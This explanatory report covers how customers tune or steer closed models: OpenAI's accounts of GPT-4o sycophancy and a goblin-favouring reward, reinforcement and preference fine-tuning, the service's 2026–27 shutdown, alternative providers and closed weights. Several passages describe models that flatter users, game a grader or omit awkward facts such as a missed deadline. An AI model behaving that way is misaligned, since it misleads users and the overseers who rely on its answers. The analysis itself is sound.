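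Customers had similar options for dealing with the models' mentions of goblins, though only OpenAI could train the models to stop. A ChatGPT user could choose another personality or ask for plainer language. A business could draw several answers and have its own reward model reject the ones that mentioned creatures. Codex users could also change the instructions that OpenAI had added, and OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the line about goblins, so that the model can mention them again.

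A host with the same problem could remove the faulty reward and retrain from an earlier copy, or collect a few hundred pairs in which the plain answer is labelled better than the one that mentions a goblin. The host would also have to notice the problem without the help of ChatGPT's millions of users.

### How much OpenAI's accounts establish

OpenAI is the best source for what it added to a reward and when it released a model, because outsiders can't see either. Both accounts embarrass the company, which makes their admissions more believable. OpenAI's explanations of the causes are less certain.

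For GPT-4o, OpenAI offers only an "early assessment" that several changes may have contributed to the model's sycophancy. In its first statement, a few days earlier, it had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The two explanations are compatible, but OpenAI reports no experiment in which it retrained the model without the thumbs-up signal, which would be the obvious way to test either explanation.

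The evidence about goblins is better, but the audit compared whole answers, and answers that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too. The reward may have favoured that playfulness rather than the goblins themselves. OpenAI could test this by replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word in each answer and scoring it again. The 76.2% figure also measures only how often the reward favoured creatures, not by how much, and a tiny preference in most datasets might matter less than a large one in a few.

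Outsiders can confirm that GPT-4o was sycophantic, but not why. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a model exploiting quirks in the people who evaluate it. That fits OpenAI's account of the thumbs-up signal, but outsiders can't check how much the signal contributed. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that there was "no accountability" and asked when people would get a real understanding of how the model changes from day to day. By contrast, outsiders can use Apertus's published weights to check what caused its needless refusals.

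These two faults were also easy for users to see. If a reward trained a model to leave out awkward facts, such as a deadline the client had already missed, users would be much less likely to notice, and OpenAI might never investigate. Two candid reports therefore give little idea of how often a provider's rewards go wrong.

### Training o4-mini on a customer's grader

OpenAI began selling reinforcement fine-tuning to verified organisations in 2025, for a reasoning model called o4-mini. The customer starts by writing a grader. In OpenAI's example, the model answers questions about a company's security with "yes", "no" or "needs review", then explains why. Half of the reward is for a verdict that exactly matches the correct one. The other half comes from GPT-4o, which receives the company's policy and a sample answer, and scores the explanation from 0 to 1. A correct verdict with an explanation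 scored 0.75 therefore earns 0.875, while a wrong verdict earns at most 0.5.

The customer then uploads up to 50,000 training prompts and up to 1,000 test prompts, although OpenAI suggests starting with a few dozen or a few hundred. An automated system screens both sets before training. OpenAI's platform then samples responses, scores them and updates the model.

OpenAI's guide includes a log from one such run. Step 10 of 20 took about 12 minutes and used roughly 500 answers, with an average of 3,330 reasoning tokens per answer. At that rate, the whole run would take about four hours and use about 10,000 answers, fewer than half as many as Agrawal and colleagues used in a typical GRPO run.

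During training, the customer can follow the average reward and pause the job to test a partly trained version. OpenAI saves a version at each validation step but keeps only the three with the highest average reward on the test prompts. This is risky if the grader has faults, because an over-optimised version may well score highest, and OpenAI may already have deleted a better one. OpenAI warns that a model can learn to score well with the grader without giving correct answers, and tells customers to inspect the model's answers before using it. Pausing the job early is a sensible precaution, since each pause produces a version the customer can use.

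After training, OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories of harmful output, such as hate, violence and advice that breaks OpenAI's policies. If too many answers in any category fail, OpenAI blocks the model. Otherwise the customer receives an ID to use in requests in place of an ordinary model's name, but OpenAI keeps the weights.

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning updates* reports that Accordance, an early customer, saw a 40% improvement on tax and accounting tasks. This is hard to interpret without the starting score, and a rise from 50% correct to either 70% or 90% could be called a 40% improvement. OpenAI also offered a 50% discount to customers who shared their datasets, but an advice service with confidential cases would have to turn it down.

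### Where a customer's reward model could fit in

Reinforcement fine-tuning is poorly suited to many of the qualities that reward models capture. OpenAI recommends it for tasks on which experts working independently reach the same answer. The training won't help if the model never succeeds at a task or already gets the maximum score. OpenAI mentions style as a possible goal, but Microsoft (2026), which sells the same kind of training for o4-mini, advises against using it for style or tone. Microsoft's advice is probably safer for a first attempt. The advice service could use a grader to check dates and amounts, but advisers may disagree about which of two replies is more tactful.

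It's also unclear how easily a customer could use its own trained reward model as the grader. OpenAI's guide lists exact matching, text similarity, Python code and scores from another OpenAI model. The most direct way to include staff preferences would be to describe them in that scoring model's instructions, making it an LLM judge. Microsoft also lists "endpoint-based" graders, which appear to fetch a score from a server the customer chooses. If so, a customer could host its reward model there and have Microsoft train o4-mini on the scores.

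OpenAI also offered preference tuning, which used DPO, on models in the GPT-4.1 family. According to OpenAI, customers uploaded prompts, each with a preferred and a non-preferred answer, and could train only on text and on a single reply at a time. OpenAI recommended supervised fine-tuning on some of the preferred answers first, then DPO on the pairs. The finished model then went through the same 13 safety checks.

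Customers could set β anywhere between 0 and 2 or let OpenAI choose. The effect of training varies widely across that range. If advisers prefer the cautious answer B to the confident answer A four times out of five, then at the optimum of the standard DPO loss, training multiplies the odds of B against A by 4 to the power of 1/β.

| β | Increase in the odds of B |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2 times |
| 1 | 4 times |
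| 0.5 | 16 times |
| 0.1 | about 1 million times |

A real run would stop far short of the last figure, but the table shows why a customer should try several settings.

A reward model could supply the pairs. The advice service could draw ten answers to each question from GPT-4.1, score them all, and upload the best and worst as a pair. After training, it could repeat the process with ten new answers from the tuned model, provided OpenAI accepted that model as a starting point for another job. This would be a manual form of online DPO, with the customer choosing the pairs and OpenAI changing the weights. Training on these pairs would shift the closed model's own probabilities, which best-of-n and a better prompt can't do. So while this service was open, customers could use reward models to steer a closed model in much the same way as an open one.

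### The end of OpenAI's service

OpenAI is closing these services in stages. OpenAI lists the limits on new jobs, and tuned models shut down with their base models.

| Date | What ends |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | New jobs for organisations that had never used fine-tuning |
| 2 July 2026 | New jobs for organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days |
| 23 October 2026 | o4-mini, GPT-4.1 nano and their tuned versions, as scheduled |
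| 6 January 2027 | New jobs for everyone else |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, their mini versions and all tuned versions of these |

The October closure almost certainly went ahead. OpenAI's *Deprecations* scheduled it, and by 18 November OpenAI had removed o4-mini and every other model due to close that day from its list of upcoming shutdowns. OpenAI's *Changelog* has no entry for the closure, but this is weak evidence against it, because the *Changelog* also has no entry for 23 July, when OpenAI shut down more than a dozen other models.

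Since o4-mini was the only model that customers could train with a grader, OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning effectively ended then, about eleven weeks before the official last day for new jobs. Customers could still train GPT-4.1 on preference pairs, but a customer who does so in the first days of January will be able to use the tuned model for little more than a week. OpenAI says some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date.

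Customers got less notice than they had reason to expect. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one developer predicted that GPT-4.1 would get OpenAI's usual six months. OpenAI's table lists 14 October 2026 as the notice date for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, three months before they close. OpenAI's policy has exceptions, including one for specialised variants, but the table doesn't list any.

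OpenAI also planned to shut down its Evals product on 30 November 2026. OpenAI's guide told customers to use Evals to inspect a tuned model's answers for signs that the model had learned to exploit the grader.

### Can prompts replace the training?

OpenAI says it is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning because customers no longer need fine-tuning as much. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes an email in which OpenAI told developers that newer models follow instructions and formats much better, and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster". OpenAI added that it was seeing fewer uses that require fine-tuning.

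Price is a strong argument for prompting in a small organisation. GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI recommends as the replacement for GPT-4.1, costs $0.10 per million input tokens. If the advice service adds 2,000 tokens of instructions to every request, 100,000 questions cost it an extra $20. In experiments by Agrawal and colleagues, automatic prompt improvement also beat short GRPO runs on most tasks.

Light fine-tuning can also disappoint. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Thomson Reuters tried it before building Thomson, and found the models got better at the target tasks but worse at others. Sawers quotes Jeremy Howard, a pioneer of fine-tuning language models, as saying in 2023 that he still didn't know how to fine-tune models properly and hadn't met anybody who felt they did.

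But prompting isn't always enough. Lorica describes C3 AI, a software company whose products depend on a system of data types that doesn't appear in public training data. When models could look up the documentation, they passed 11% of the company's coding tests. Adding agents and tools raised this to about 60% for leading models, but each response took around two minutes. C3 AI chose to train its own models instead. The original models lacked knowledge, which a preference reward wouldn't supply either. But the delay would matter just as much to an advice service with a caller waiting.

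OpenAI may also have caused part of the fall in demand. In the forum thread, a customer pointed out that supervised fine-tuning was available only for GPT-4.1 models and reinforcement learning only for o4-mini. These models date from April 2025. In May 2026, customers therefore had to choose between tuning a year-old model and prompting GPT-5.5. Many would choose GPT-5.5 even if they would have preferred to tune it.

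Sawers also quotes Laurie Voss of Arize, which makes tools for monitoring AI systems. Voss sees a split between a few companies that train models more than ever, such as Cursor, and everyone else, who now improve the prompts, tools and tests around a model. That fits the cases here fairly well. Cursor and Thomson Reuters trained open-weight models, so a provider couldn't stop them by ending a service.

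### What other providers have offered

Customers can still tune some closed models after OpenAI's withdrawal, including some of OpenAI's own. Microsoft runs many OpenAI models on its cloud and sells training through a platform called Foundry. In April 2026 it extended reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini to 13 of its regions at lower prices, the same month OpenAI announced the model's retirement from its own service. A copy of Microsoft's documentation also lists reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 in private preview, open only to selected customers. Microsoft (2026) published instructions for DPO in Foundry in February.

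Microsoft has also kept some older models open to training for longer, letting organisations that were already tuning GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini by the end of March 2026 continue until at least the end of September. It plans to keep running the tuned GPT-4o models until 31 March 2027, eleven weeks after OpenAI stops.

| Service | Models | Training on offer | Date of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Foundry | o4-mini | Reinforcement fine-tuning with a grader | April 2026 |
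| Microsoft Foundry | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, existing customers only | Fine-tuning until at least the end of September 2026 | February 2026 |
| Google Vertex AI | Gemini models | Managed fine-tuning | May 2026 |
| Amazon Bedrock | Anthropic's Claude models | Managed fine-tuning | May 2026 |
| Amazon Nova Forge | Amazon's Nova models | Further training from saved checkpoints | October 2026 |

The entries for Google and Anthropic come from Sawers. "Managed fine-tuning" can mean several things, so before paying for a service, a customer with a reward model should ask whether it accepts preference pairs or scores, and whether it can fine-tune the model they want. If the service accepts only example answers, the customer could still use the reward model to choose them, by generating many answers and uploading the best, though this is a weaker form of steering than reinforcement learning.

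In Foundry, Vertex AI and Bedrock, the provider trains and runs the customer's model on its own cloud. The customer can lose that model when the provider retires the base model.

Nova Forge lets customers do more than ordinary fine-tuning. According to Lorica, it supplies checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training, and a managed service for continuing training from them. Starting from an early checkpoint could let a customer mix in its own data before the provider's post-training has set the model's behaviour. Lorica links to a December 2025 CNBC report that gives the price as $100,000 a year.

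Reddit used Nova Forge to build a moderation model because it wanted one that took into account how its communities behave. Reddit says the model misses fewer threats and does work that previously took several models. Lorica gives no figures, and Reddit doesn't separate the effect of early checkpoints from the effect of a lot of good data. Even so, the case shows that a customer can change a closed model quite deeply if the provider sells that level of access. A buyer should settle in the contract whether it may take the finished weights away, because otherwise Amazon still decides how long the model runs.

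### Why the weights stay closed

OpenAI's fine-tuning guides don't explain why customers can't download the models they tune. The likely reasons are misuse, theft, cost and commercial interest. Of these, OpenAI's documents on fine-tuning mention only misuse, and only in part.

OpenAI treats misuse as a reason to supervise customers' training. It says that it screens training data "for product safety reasons", and it blocks tuned models that fail its tests. If a customer had the weights, OpenAI could do neither, and it couldn't recall the copy. This is a good reason not to hand over the weights of a powerful model. It's a weaker reason to end a hosted service in which the provider keeps control, and OpenAI hasn't cited misuse as a reason for doing so.

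Hosted training isn't completely safe, though. Mentions of goblins spread from prompts with a reward to prompts without one, and a customer's reward could have similar side effects. OpenAI tests tuned models for 13 kinds of harm, but a model could pass every test and still agree with everything its users say.

Theft becomes more likely with every organisation that holds a copy of the weights, and most customers can't protect a file as well as a large provider can. A competitor could also study the weights. OpenAI doesn't mention this in its guides or in the email that Sawers quotes, but it probably played some part.

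Some customers suspect that OpenAI gave up fine-tuning because of its **cost**. One contributor to the forum thread guessed that OpenAI had stopped until it had computing power to spare. In another thread, *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a customer wondered whether the move was a way to save money, and said that it hurt the main appeal of OpenAI's services. OpenAI's email describes how customers can save money by using prompts but doesn't discuss OpenAI's own costs. Those are probably considerable, because a provider has to keep an old base model running for as long as anyone uses a tuned version of it. Rinat Abdullin, an AI consultant whom Sawers quotes, thinks that fine-tuning has become too expensive, risky and slow for vendors as well as users. Giving customers the weights would solve the cost problem for providers, since customers would then pay to run the model themselves.

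Providers have a **commercial interest** in keeping the weights, because a customer who has them no longer needs to pay for each request. They would also normally want to keep selling hosted tuning, because customers can't take the tuned model elsewhere. OpenAI ended its tuning service anyway, which makes its claim about falling demand more believable, or suggests that the service cost more than it earned.

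Customers' strongest complaint is about money they have already spent. In the first thread, one customer asked whether the money and computing they had put into a tuned GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted when OpenAI retired it. Most of it would be, because they can reuse the prompts, the preference pairs and the grader's instructions with another model but have to pay for the training again.

The arguments about misuse and theft are also much weaker for old models. Open models trail closed ones closely enough that by January 2027 anyone will probably be able to download something better than GPT-4.1. OpenAI has released weights before, including those of gpt-oss-120b. It could give customers the weights of their tuned versions of GPT-4.1 when it retires the model, perhaps for a fee, though the weights might still reveal methods it uses in newer models. For now, OpenAI offers these customers a newer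 model to move to and, in some cases, dedicated capacity on its machines.
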